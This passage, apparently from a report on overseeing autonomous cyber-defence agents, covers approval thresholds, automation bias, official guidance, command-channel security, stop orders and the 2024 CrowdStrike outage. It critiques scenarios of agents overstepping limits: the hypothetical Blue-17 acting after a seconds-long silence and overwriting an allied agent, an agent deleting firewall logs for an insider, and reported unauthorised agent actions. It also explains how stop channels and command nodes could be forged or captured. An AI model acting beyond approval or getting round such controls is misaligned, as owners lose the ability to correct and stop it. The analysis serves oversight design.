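In the earlier comparison between acting and asking, a 9% chance that an alert is genuine (*p*) means the agent should act without asking only if the harm from waiting (*W*) is more than about ten times the harm from a mistake (*M*). Quarantining an unknown program on one laptop may pass that test, but isolating the hospital pharmacy server from the earlier example almost certainly will not. That example assumed 95% certainty. For 95% of alerts to be genuine on an ordinary day, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 190,000.

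A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's, but they often aren't. Both checks may wrongly flag an unusual software update as malware for the same reason. False alarms also tend to cluster, so one update could set off hundreds in one afternoon. The owner should therefore count the people and services the agent would have disrupted, as well as the false alarms.

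### Approval settings in security products

Commercial security products already let customers choose whether actions happen automatically or need approval. Microsoft's documentation for Defender for Endpoint, which protects laptops and servers, describes five levels of automation that a customer can set for each group of devices. At the highest level, the product deals with files it classifies as malicious without approval, and at the lowest it takes no automated action. The levels in between require approval for all files, for files in core system folders, or for files outside temporary folders. Microsoft recommends full automation, and analysts can review and undo actions afterwards.

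A file's location is a rough guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Removing a system file is more likely to stop a computer from working than removing a recent download. But a finance department may keep its only copy of an important spreadsheet in the downloads folder, and a setting based on folders would treat it like any other download.

SentinelOne, another vendor, bases the choice on how confident its product is in a detection. Customers set one policy for threats the product classes as malicious and another for those it classes as suspicious. In "Detect" mode the product raises an alert, while in "Protect" mode it also stops the process and quarantines the file. A customer can therefore automate the response to malicious files and have an analyst review suspicious ones.

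Darktrace's product learns the normal behaviour of each device on a network and responds to departures from it. In human confirmation mode, an analyst must approve its actions. In autonomous mode, it acts by itself, and customers can schedule that mode for nights and weekends. One of its responses holds a device to its usual pattern of connections for a limited time, which interrupts less work than disconnecting the device. Darktrace has published accounts of attacks that progressed while the product waited for confirmation. These are useful examples of the harm delay can cause, but a vendor has less reason to publish cases in which an analyst's refusal prevented an outage.

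### How well people approve

Sending every alarm to a person doesn't work either. At five minutes each, the 1,100 alarms in the example would take about 92 hours to review. If the million events arrive in a single day, the owner would need about a dozen analysts just for this work.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). Many of the alarms that practitioners described were "benign triggers", in which a detection rule worked as written but the activity had a legitimate explanation. An analyst has to know what the business was doing that day to recognise one. This is a strong argument for asking a person to approve the agent's response, provided that person has time to investigate.

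People also tend to agree with machines. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to mention an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students who had only the instruments. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. These students were not security analysts, but Parasuraman and Manzey found similar failures among experts in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), and concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

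Automatic assent changes the value of asking. Let *a* be the share of mistaken requests that the analyst approves anyway. If the analyst never refuses a justified request, the agent should act at once when

*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*) × *M*

If the analyst catches every mistake, *a* is zero and the agent should ask unless *W* is ten times *M*, as before. If the analyst approves 90% of the mistaken requests, the agent should act as soon as *W* is about equal to *M*. The threshold drops because the analyst is adding little, not because the agent has become safe to leave alone, so the owner should send fewer requests with better evidence attached. The owner can measure *a* by mixing in test requests that the analyst ought to refuse.

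The last problem is loss of skill. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators to handle the hardest cases but removes the routine practice that would prepare them. She was writing about industrial control rooms. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence from four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other factors may have contributed. An owner who expects analysts to overrule an agent should have them investigate some incidents from the beginning without it.

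### Official advice since 2023

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, published a study of autonomous cyber defence with the Alan Turing Institute in 2023. Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 23 experts, and found no such system in operational use. Three of their requirements for a trustworthy system concern its relationship with its operators:

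- Directability: operators can redirect or terminate the system.
- Observability: operators receive enough data to know what is happening and how well the system is performing.
- Auditability: the system records its decisions and the reasons for them, even when it acts too fast for people to follow.

None of these requires approval before an action. The CSET researchers observed that an agent loses its speed advantage if it waits for a person at every step, and that human defenders rarely have full authority to act either. They suggested setting an agent's autonomy according to the complexity of the action and the impact of an error. Impact is the better guide, since wiping a computer may take only one command. The researchers also asked policymakers to decide how capable and trustworthy an agent must be for each level of risk, and left open whether some actions should always need a person.

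*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives firmer advice. Agencies in the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote it, led by ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced it on 1 May. The guidance covers AI agents in general, mainly those built on large language models. It advises owners to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval for those where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. It also advises that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval.

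That last recommendation fills a gap in the NATO design. Kott and colleagues give an example in which an agent asks the command node whether to delete a suspicious application when it "detects a condition where C2's decision is needed", but they do not specify who defines that condition. Under the Five Eyes advice, the owner would define it.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In their example, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because it has permission. They suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a human to agree as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents is worth less if they all run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

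Overall, the agencies advise using such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is more useful as advice about where to start, since the same document recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages and withdrawing that independence after failures. Taken literally, the advice would rule out much of what a cyber-defence agent is for, including isolating a server with a person's approval.

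In May, the UK's NCSC, one of the co-authors, followed up with its own advice that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An agent on a jammed vehicle would fail the monitoring requirement while the jamming lasted. The NCSC issued interim guidance on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

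The August advice is the more practical of the two. As Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, owners should tell an agent in writing which actions it must never take and when to stop and seek approval. But the NCSC warns them not to rely on written instructions alone. An agent based on a language model can lose an instruction during a long task, when the system compresses earlier text to save space. It is safer to put the approval step outside the model. For example, the agent could have no password for isolating servers until an analyst approves the request and another program issues a single-use one. The Five Eyes guidance recommends temporary credentials of this kind for high-impact actions.

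The NCSC also suggests that organisations begin experiments during office hours, when people are watching, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. A company that turns on automatic response only at night has a good reason, since nobody is there to answer, but it is trusting the agent first when a mistake would last longest. It could run the agent in confirmation mode by day for a few months and see how often analysts reject its proposals.

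### The US Army's unfinished policy

On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 technology executives, from companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on AI in cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The scenario was a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to launch attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond.

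Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked whether human involvement should vary between peace and conflict. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said afterwards that he wanted a "risk acceptance continuum" to show when agents could act alone. Participants also discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate in full, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, but they settled none of these questions. Executives took turns offering suggestions and officers asked questions, but they did not simulate the fighting in detail, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. The exercise therefore provides no evidence that more autonomous agents would have done better, and several of the companies present sell such tools.

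War strengthens the case for giving agents more authority, because delay does more harm and a larger share of alarms is likely to be real. In the large attack in the table above, for example, 91% of the same detector's alarms were real. But mistakes also do more harm in a war, and an enemy could stage a noisy attack to trigger the looser rules and then exploit them. A named commander should therefore decide when the wartime rules begin, and the rules should lapse unless that commander renews them.

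*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that as of October the Army still kept a person in the loop for all of its agents' work. Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board inside Army Cyber Command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. This is a sensible way to authorise autonomous defence in ordinary times, because the board has time to look at the agent's record and neither the agent nor a hurried operator can extend the agent's powers. But a board that meets to review routine work may be too slow in a crisis, so the continuum still matters.

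### What the law requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not apply to a cyber-defence agent on a military network. The law of war and other military rules on cyber operations still do. AICA on an armed drone is a harder case, because the directive covers the drone if it is an autonomous weapon, and an agent that can shut down the drone's computers affects how the weapon behaves.

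Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. For most systems, the article does not require them to approve each action.

The Act's high-risk category includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under recital 55, components intended solely for cyber security should not count as safety components, so an agent that only guards a power grid is probably outside the category. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not create rules of their own. The recital also would not cover an agent that controlled pumps or balanced electricity supply as well. The Act separately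 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For a typical company agent, then, Article 14 is more useful as a checklist than as a source of legal duties.

### Approving a category or a single case

The owner has to choose between approving a category of actions in advance and approving each action as it arises, because little in the law settles the question. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, argue for advance approval. They describe a "governance latency gap", in which a system has to act faster than any person can judge or authorise the action. A smart grid might need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, but the authorisation procedures take minutes or longer. Authority then has to come from the limits that engineers build in beforehand.

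Yazdinejad and colleagues' main example is hypothetical, and they acknowledge that fully agentic defence is still largely conceptual. But advance approval is already familiar in power engineering, where protective relays disconnect faulty equipment without waiting for someone to authorise it. However, a relay trips at a fixed threshold that engineers can test, while an agent chooses among several responses. Yazdinejad and colleagues partly accept this difference. In their scenario, the agent may isolate part of the computer network on its own, but it needs a person's authorisation to alter the relays' protection logic or operate physical switches.

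Approving a category of actions has advantages besides speed. The people who write the rule can consult the staff it will affect and test it on past incidents, while an analyst at three in the morning must decide within minutes from a single alarm. Analysts also avoid the stream of requests that leads them to approve actions without checking them.

The main objection to setting approval rules in advance is that nobody can foresee every case. A rule that permits the agent to isolate laptops will also apply to a laptop that a surgeon is using during an operation. An analyst reviewing the request might know about the operation, or might know that the IT department was installing an update that evening. The owner can give the agent some of this information beforehand, such as a list of essential machines and a calendar of planned changes, but both will be incomplete.

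Accountability is another difficulty. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that when nobody approves an action at the time, responsibility spreads among designers, operators, vendors and owners. A signed rule with a named approver reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the approver may have signed off on the behaviour of an earlier version of the agent. Approval should therefore expire when the agent learns something new or the vendor updates its model. Approving each case has a similar weakness, since an analyst who approves the two-hundredth request of a shift is formally responsible but may have exercised no judgement.

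Approval by category is the better choice when the owner can undo the action and waiting would be costly. Approval case by case is better for actions with lasting or wide effects, as long as the requests are few enough for somebody to examine. A hospital could combine them in one written rule:

> The agent may isolate any staff laptop outside the operating theatres for up to two hours if two independent checks detect ransomware. After five laptops in an hour, it must ask the duty analyst before isolating another. It must always ask before isolating a server. The head of IT security approves this rule for six months or until the next model update, whichever comes first.

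## Building a command channel that works and can be trusted

Rules like the hospital's depend on a working command channel. To isolate a sixth laptop, the agent has to get its request to the duty analyst and verify that the answer comes from the analyst and not from the intruder. The owner also needs the channel to give unprompted orders, such as to change priorities, install an update or stop. But every message may help an attacker find the agent, and anyone who takes over the channel can command the defence.

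### A master agent or a network of equals

Kott and colleagues compare a master agent that directs its clients with a network of equal agents that decide together. The two layouts fail differently when a node breaks down or an enemy takes it over.

| Event | Master and clients | Network of equals |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary agent fails | The master can no longer see or protect that machine | That machine has no protection, though its neighbours go on defending theirs |
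| The master fails | Simple clients have nobody to make decisions for them | Does not arise |
| An enemy captures an ordinary agent | It can send the master false data and ignore orders | It can mislead its peers, sway joint decisions and corrupt what they learn from each other |
| An enemy captures the master | The enemy can command every client | Does not arise |
| The owner sends an order to all | One message is enough, unless the master has failed or an enemy has captured it | The order must reach each agent directly or through its peers |

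Sending one order to every agent is much easier with a master. Suppose the owner wants to stop 20 agents and has a 90% chance of reaching any one of them. With a master that can reach all its clients, the order reaches everyone 90% of the time. If the owner has to contact 20 equal agents separately, and their links fail independently, the chance of reaching them all is only 12%. Equal agents can improve these odds by passing the order to one another. A captured agent may delay or drop the order, but can't alter it unnoticed if every recipient can check that it came from the owner.

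The clients may also be full copies of the master, ready to replace it. This makes losing the master less serious, but the copies need a rule for deciding when it is gone. If they assume it is gone whenever they lose contact with it, an attacker who splits the network in two can leave each part with its own master. The owner's order to stop may then reach only one of them.

Agents of equal rank can protect themselves against a single bad member by voting. In the NATO workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Thomas and Drašar suggest running, for example, three implementations of an agent and letting the majority choose the next action. But an enemy who adds four fake agents to a group of three genuine ones controls the vote. This is called a Sybil attack, and preventing it requires a reliable way to verify which agents belong to the group.

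A master is usually the better choice for a company with dependable links, because the owner can guard it closely and reach every agent through it. On a vehicle that may lose parts in combat, the clients need to be able to defend their own machines if the master is lost. In either case, the agents should accept the most serious orders only if they come from the owner, so that a captured master cannot issue them on its own.

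### What each message costs

A concealed agent risks discovery whenever it communicates. If each message has a probability *p* of revealing the agent, and the chances are independent, the probability of discovery after *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, 69 messages bring the chance of discovery to about 50%. An agent that reports every hour sends that many in under three days, while one that reports daily takes about ten weeks. The 1% is only illustrative, since the real probability depends on the network, the channel and the malware.

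| Chance per message | Messages until discovery is about as likely as not | With hourly reports | With daily reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 14 hours | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 69 | Under 3 days | 10 weeks |
| 0.1% | 693 | 29 days | Nearly 2 years |

Several agents together reach these totals sooner than one does. Ten agents that each report once a day send 70 messages in a week. An attacker who finds one agent will probably look for the others. The number of links between agents also depends on the layout, since a master with nine clients needs only nine links, while ten equal agents can have up to 45.

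The chances of detecting each message are probably not independent. For example, there might be a 1% chance that the malware can recognise the agent's messages at all, in which case it spots the first one. Each message alone still has a 1% chance of revealing the agent, but so do 69 messages together, so hourly reports would be no more dangerous than daily ones. Alternatively, later messages might be easier to detect because the attacker can collect messages until a pattern emerges. If the probability starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each message, the risk reaches 50% after 29 messages, or just over a day of hourly reports. The owner could have a test team hunt for the agent over several weeks to find out which case is closer to the truth.

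A change in the volume of command traffic may also show attackers that the defenders have noticed them, according to guidance on commanding security tools from OASIS, a standards organisation. In the NATO group's example of the parked vehicle, the malware detects that diagnostics have started and moves on to the battle management system. An agent at the command centre then detects the growing number of alerts and sends status queries to the agents on the vehicle. The centre can see a pattern that a single agent might miss, but its queries add traffic while the malware is active.

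Kott and colleagues want AICA's channels to be as covert as feasible. Concealment lowers *p*, but not to zero, and it may keep the owner's security staff from telling a hidden report from an intruder's traffic. The design also lets the command node make agents undiscoverable to one another during a severe attack. In a network of equals, that could remove the paths agents use to pass on orders.

An agent can send fewer messages by reporting only when something happens, but then the owner can't tell a quiet week from a failed agent. A daily status message would reveal a failure within about a day, but in the example above it would give the agent a one-half chance of being discovered over ten weeks. On a company network, where the agent gains little by hiding, it can report every minute.

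### OpenC2, a standard language for orders

A large organisation may own security tools from many vendors, each with its own commands. OpenC2 gives them a common language. OASIS published the first version in 2019 as the *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0*, and a draft of version 2.0 followed in May 2024.

Every OpenC2 order has an action and a target. The draft from OASIS lists 20 actions, including "deny", "contain", "delete", "restore" and "stop". Developers may add new targets but not new actions, which keeps the vocabulary consistent between products. A shortened version of one of its sample orders looks like this:

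```
{"action": "deny",
 "target": {"ipv4_connection":
   {"dst_addr": "198.2.3.4", "dst_port": 80}},
 "args": {"response_requested": "ack"}}
```

This orders a firewall to block connections to one address on port 80, which web traffic commonly uses, and asks for an acknowledgement. The firewall replies:

```
{"status": 102}
```

Code 102 means that the firewall has accepted the order but not yet completed it. Code 200 means success, 401 means that the order lacks valid credentials, and 501 means that the tool cannot do what the sender wants. An owner who mistakes 102 for success may believe that the firewall has closed a connection that is still open.

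The sender can ask for an acknowledgement, a progress report, the final result or no reply at all. If the sender wants no reply, the tool should respond only when something goes wrong. This suits an agent that has to limit its messages, but the sender can't tell a lost order from a successful one. AICA uses a longer exchange of four messages with its command node. The agent asks a question, receives an order, answers "will do" or "cannot do" with a reason, and later reports the result. If each message has a 1% chance of revealing the agent, the whole exchange has a 3.9% chance of doing so.

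An OpenC2 order without a time limit lasts indefinitely. If a firewall blocks a connection under such an order and its command link then fails, the owner can't cancel the block remotely. Orders to an agent with an unreliable link should therefore normally include an end time.

OpenC2 works best for specific actions. An owner can query a tool for the orders it supports, which is useful when agents come from several vendors. Setting a priority, such as protecting the payroll database first this week, is harder. The owner would probably have to use the general action "set" with a target that the agent's developer had defined for priorities.

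OASIS describes the language as "necessary but insufficient" for a coordinated response. It assumes that somebody has already detected the attack and decided what to do, and that other systems have authenticated the sender and the recipient. Messages can include a digital signature, and the draft recommends using one unless something else protects them. It does not specify how the recipient finds and validates the right key, so the owner has to solve that separately.

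### How an agent recognises a genuine order

To sign an order, the owner's software combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the owner should have. The agent checks the result with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, somebody with the private key signed the order and nobody has altered it since. The agent needs only the public key, so an enemy who captures the agent can't sign orders in the owner's name.

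Anyone who can check a message with a shared secret key can also forge one. Kott and colleagues expect friendly agents to carry some pre-shared keys. Shared keys can protect conversations between agents, but they are a poor way to authenticate the owner's orders, because an enemy who captured one agent could use its keys to command the rest.

A valid signature doesn't show that an order is recent. An attacker might record a genuine stop order during maintenance on Monday and resend it during an attack on Friday. A signed timestamp lets the agent reject old orders. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019), the source of the Blue-17 scenario, describes a peer's reply that carries both a signature and a timestamp. To use timestamps, the agent needs an accurate clock and a rule for how old an order may be. A ten-minute limit would stop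 most replays, but might also block a genuine order that jamming had delayed on its way to a vehicle. Numbering the orders helps, because the agent can accept a late order once and refuse any copy.

The agent also has to know which key belongs to whom. Kott and colleagues consider three arrangements. A central authority can manage all the keys, which makes it easy to withdraw a key but gives the enemy a single target. Separate authorities for small groups limit the damage from a capture. If the agents generate keys themselves, there is no central target, but the owner may find it harder to track which agents belong to the network.

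They also mention a scheme for small devices that gives each one a random selection of keys from a large pool. If every device has 30 keys from a pool of 1,000, any two have about a 60% chance of sharing at least one. An enemy who captures a device gets 3% of the pool and can read or forge messages that other devices protect with those keys.

Keys identify a device, but malware on that device may be able to use them. Kott and colleagues want each agent to have a root of trust in hardware, such as a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, to provide evidence that the software is intact. As the device starts, the chip stores hashes of the device's software, short fingerprints that change if the software does. In remote attestation, the device sends evidence of its state to the owner or another agent, which compares the hashes with the expected ones.

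But the chip takes these measurements only at start-up, so malware that arrives later leaves them unchanged, and a vehicle's computer may run for days or weeks without restarting. Kott and colleagues conclude that AICA needs new techniques for checking software while it runs. Learning also complicates measurement because each update to the agent's model changes its fingerprint. The owner can either leave the learned part out of the measurement, which creates a gap that malware could exploit, or approve each new version, which requires contact with the agent.

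Agents could also give one another reputation scores based on their behaviour, which can reveal changes after start-up. But a captured agent may behave well until the enemy needs it, and a sound agent may look suspicious when it responds to an unusual attack.

### When an enemy captures a key or the command node

| Protection | What it establishes | If an enemy steals one agent's key | If an enemy controls the command node |
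|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who signed a message, and that nobody has altered it | False reports appear to come from that agent | False orders appear genuine if the node holds the signing key |
| Timestamp or order number | That a message is not an old copy | The enemy can sign new reports with the current time | The enemy can sign new orders with the current time |
| Key management | Which keys belong to the network | The enemy has a place in the network until the owner revokes the key | The enemy may be able to enrol fake agents |
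| Attestation at start-up | That a device started with approved software | Later malware can still use the key | The node can hide or falsify the result |

The owner can revoke a stolen key, but an agent out of contact won't receive the revocation. Keys that expire after a day limit how long a thief can use them. But after two days of jamming, the command node's key would have expired, and the agent would reject orders from its real owner too. The owner could keep a longer-lasting backup key for when this happens, preferably on a device with no network connection. The owner should also use the backup key to sign revocations, since a captured command node is unlikely to revoke its own authority.

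Limiting what each key can authorise further reduces the harm a stolen key can do. OASIS treats authentication, which establishes who sent an order, separately from authorisation, which determines what that sender may order. It recommends assigning permissions by role or attribute, with conditions such as the time of day. A thief with a junior analyst's key could then release a quarantined file but not stop every agent. The agent should check these permissions itself, because an enemy who captures a command node can switch off any checks that run only there.

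OASIS also recommends a separate management network where possible. If orders travel over the ordinary network, heavy traffic can delay them, and a firewall rule meant for an attacker may block them. A separate network keeps most users away from the channel and can stay up when the main network fails. But administrators sometimes leave a weakly protected way in so that they can fix emergencies quickly, and attackers can also use it.

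### A channel that can stop every agent

The owner needs an order that stops all the agents at once, in case they all start making the same mistake. That order would also be very useful to an attacker. As OASIS points out, disabling a defence opens the way to further attacks, and an intruder might even turn the defensive tools against the network. If there is no common stop order, an attacker can't misuse it, but the owner has to stop each agent separately while the damage continues.

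One partial answer is to require signatures from several people. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of having lost a key to an enemy and a 90% chance of being reachable within ten minutes. If these chances are independent, requiring two signatures out of three is better than relying on one person in both respects:

| Signatures required | Chance that an enemy can send the order | Chance that the owner can send it within ten minutes |
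|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 97% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 73% |

In practice, the chances may not be independent. One fraudulent email could fool all three keyholders, and a flaw in the software they all use could expose every key. Each keyholder needs a separate device that displays the order before signing it, so that a captured command node can't show them one order and have them sign another. Every agent must also check the signatures itself. If a central server counts them and then sends a single command, an enemy only has to capture that server.

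Even if the keyholders' devices are secure, an attacker who controls the command node might send them false reports until they sign a harmful order in good faith. The second keyholder may also sign only because the first did. Two signatures are most useful if the keyholders have separate sources of information, for example if one is an analyst watching the agents and the other is a manager who can phone the people running the affected services.

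The number of signatures required should depend on the order. A single analyst might be able to stop one agent, while stopping all of them would take two people. The owner can also define "stop" to mean that the agents take no further action but keep recording and sending alerts, so that an enemy who forges the order gains less than by forging a complete shutdown. The owner would still need a full shutdown for agents whose monitoring is causing harm, and that order should require more approval. The possibility of forgery also weakens an agent's reason to defer to orders at all.

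Several keyholders give less protection against an honest mistake. If they all believe that a faulty update is safe, they will all approve it.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file over its own update channel that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. The file did come from CrowdStrike, so checking its origin would not have prevented the crashes.

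CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor detects and blocks attacks on individual machines. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early in startup so it can catch malware that launches before ordinary programs. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company releases new versions of the sensor software and, between releases, sends "Rapid Response Content", configuration files with patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for. These files let the company respond to new threats without changing the sensor's code.

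In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern to detect attacks that misuse the ways Windows programs communicate. Its definition had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The error went unnoticed for five months because the tests and the first patterns had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never read the missing value.

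The July file contained two new patterns, one of which required a specific match in the twenty-first field. CrowdStrike's validation program approved them because it, too, expected 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to compare the missing value, no check stopped it from reading past the end of the list into memory it should not have accessed. A fault like this usually stops only the program it occurs in, but this one occurred in the kernel and crashed the whole machine.

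CrowdStrike (2024) said it released the update at 04:09 UTC as part of regular operations, to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Machines that did not connect in that time were unaffected, according to the company's statement in SiliconANGLE (2024), so the machines most at risk were those in closest contact with the vendor.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines. That is less than 1% of the total, but many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* lists airlines, banks, media and healthcare among the sectors affected.

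Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the faulty file. Staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. As a result, a fault that had spread over the network in minutes took days to clear. By the evening of 29 July, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

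CrowdStrike identified six weaknesses and changed its procedures for each:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| The definition and the sensor disagreed about the number of inputs | The build tools check the number, and the sensor now supplies all 21 values |
| The sensor could read past the end of the list | A check in the sensor prevents this |
| Tests used only a wildcard in the last field | Tests use specific values in every field |
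| The validator assumed that 21 inputs would be present | New checks reject patterns that need more inputs than the sensor supplies |
| The company tested a new type of pattern, but not every later pattern of that type | It tests each new pattern before release |
| The new patterns had no staged release | They go to a small group first, then to successively larger ones, with a pause to look for problems |

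CrowdStrike also let customers choose when and where they receive these files, and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. According to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), its own analysis and a third-party review found that an attacker could not have exploited the bug. However, a hostile file sent over the same channel could have done similar damage.

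Staged release is probably the most important change, because it limits the harm from errors that nobody thought to test for. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million machines and seen the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 would have failed. But pausing between stages delays protection for the remaining machines. A few hours' delay would have done little harm for a routine file that gathers data, but a vendor responding to an attack already under way may have to move through the stages faster.

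The owner should release new software and detection rules in stages, but should be able to send a stop order to all agents at once. If every agent is deleting good files, sending the order to 1% of them first leaves the other 99% doing damage. An update that changes what agents may delete should be released in stages even if somebody marks it urgent, unless the people authorised to approve an emergency release agree to release it faster.

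The agent also needs a way to recover without the channel. It could keep its last working configuration and return to it automatically after a failed start. The owner could then send a corrected update remotely instead of having to send somebody to every machine. The recovery mechanism has to run before the part that failed. It should also accept only versions the owner has approved, since an attacker might otherwise force the agent back to an old version with a known weakness.

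## Deciding what the agent does when no order comes

An agent will eventually send its owner a question and get no answer. The analyst may be busy, the link may have failed, or an enemy may be jamming it. The agent usually can't tell which, and the longer it waits, the more damage a real attack does. A fallback rule sets how long the agent waits and what it may do after that.

### AICA's ask-and-wait procedure

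AICA's four-message exchange with its command node is part of a longer procedure, which Kott and colleagues illustrate with an application behaving suspiciously in a sandbox.

1. The agent asks the command node whether to delete the application.
2. If a reply arrives, the agent checks that it is authentic.
3. The agent checks whether it can carry out the order, for example whether it has the necessary permissions.
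4. It answers "will do", or "cannot do" with an explanation.
5. If it can obey, it makes a plan and carries it out. Planning includes checking whether essential services depend on the application, and finding a way to conceal the action.
6. It reports success, or failure with an explanation.

If no reply comes, the agent makes a local decision, which Kott and colleagues explain only as "agent decides what to do". They don't specify how long the agent should wait or limit what it may decide. Read literally, this allows the agent to delete the application after a short silence, even though it has just judged that deletion needed the command node's approval.

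The order of the steps is also a weakness. The agent checks what depends on the application only after it has committed to deleting it, so it may find out too late that the radio needs the application. It would be safer to check first and include the result in the original question, since the command node needs the same information to decide.

The procedure also has no step for a reply that fails the authenticity check or one that arrives late. The simplest rule for a reply that fails the check is to ignore it and keep waiting. If an order to leave the application alone arrives after the agent has quarantined it, the agent should release the application and report what happened. Each order has to identify the question it answers, or the agent might apply a late answer to the wrong application.

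### Blue-17's 28 seconds

In the Blue-17 scenario by De Lucia and colleagues, an agent makes local decisions during a silence. Blue-17 protects one device, such as an Android phone, and Blue-19 and Blue-23 protect neighbouring devices. Red-35 is the malware. The timings are invented, and De Lucia and colleagues warn that they do not represent the speed of any real system.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
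| 0 | Blue-17 is monitoring network traffic and scanning logs |
| 0.1 | Red-35 gets onto the device unnoticed |
| 0.2 | Red-35 starts its work, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks the command node for instructions |
| 3 | With no reply, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 for advice |
| 5 | Both receive the message |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting |
| 12 | Blue-17 isolates Red-35 in a honeypot |
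| 23 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines Blue-23 |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 overwrites Blue-23 with a copy of itself |

Confining Red-35 is a sensible response to an uncertain detection, but the wait beforehand is less convincing, because it has to be long enough for a person to answer. Blue-17 gives the command node under three seconds, although a message takes two seconds to reach even a neighbouring device. Blue-17 also splits its request into many pieces and sends them by different routes to hide it. No person could read the request and answer in the time left, so only an automated command node could have replied. Burak Oktenli similarly argues in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that if a system finishes an action before anyone can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, even if a human is nominally on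 the loop.

Blue-17 handles the second half of the scenario badly. It destroys its ally Blue-23 without asking for help, although it made two requests for help before confining a suspect. When the bad signature arrives, Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 "may be compromised". In the next step it concludes that Blue-23 "has been compromised", although no new evidence has come in. Blue-17 also has no need to hurry, because Red-35 is already confined. It could have ignored Blue-23's messages while it consulted Blue-19 or tried the command node again.

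### Handing a decision over and taking it back

Researchers met the same problem in an office, a much safer setting. Research on *adjustable autonomy* is about agents that hand decisions to people or other agents and take them back when necessary. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe software assistants, all called Friday, that ran day and night for a research group at the University of Southern California. If a user was late for a meeting, Friday could ask the user what to do, postpone the meeting, or tell the others whether the user would attend.

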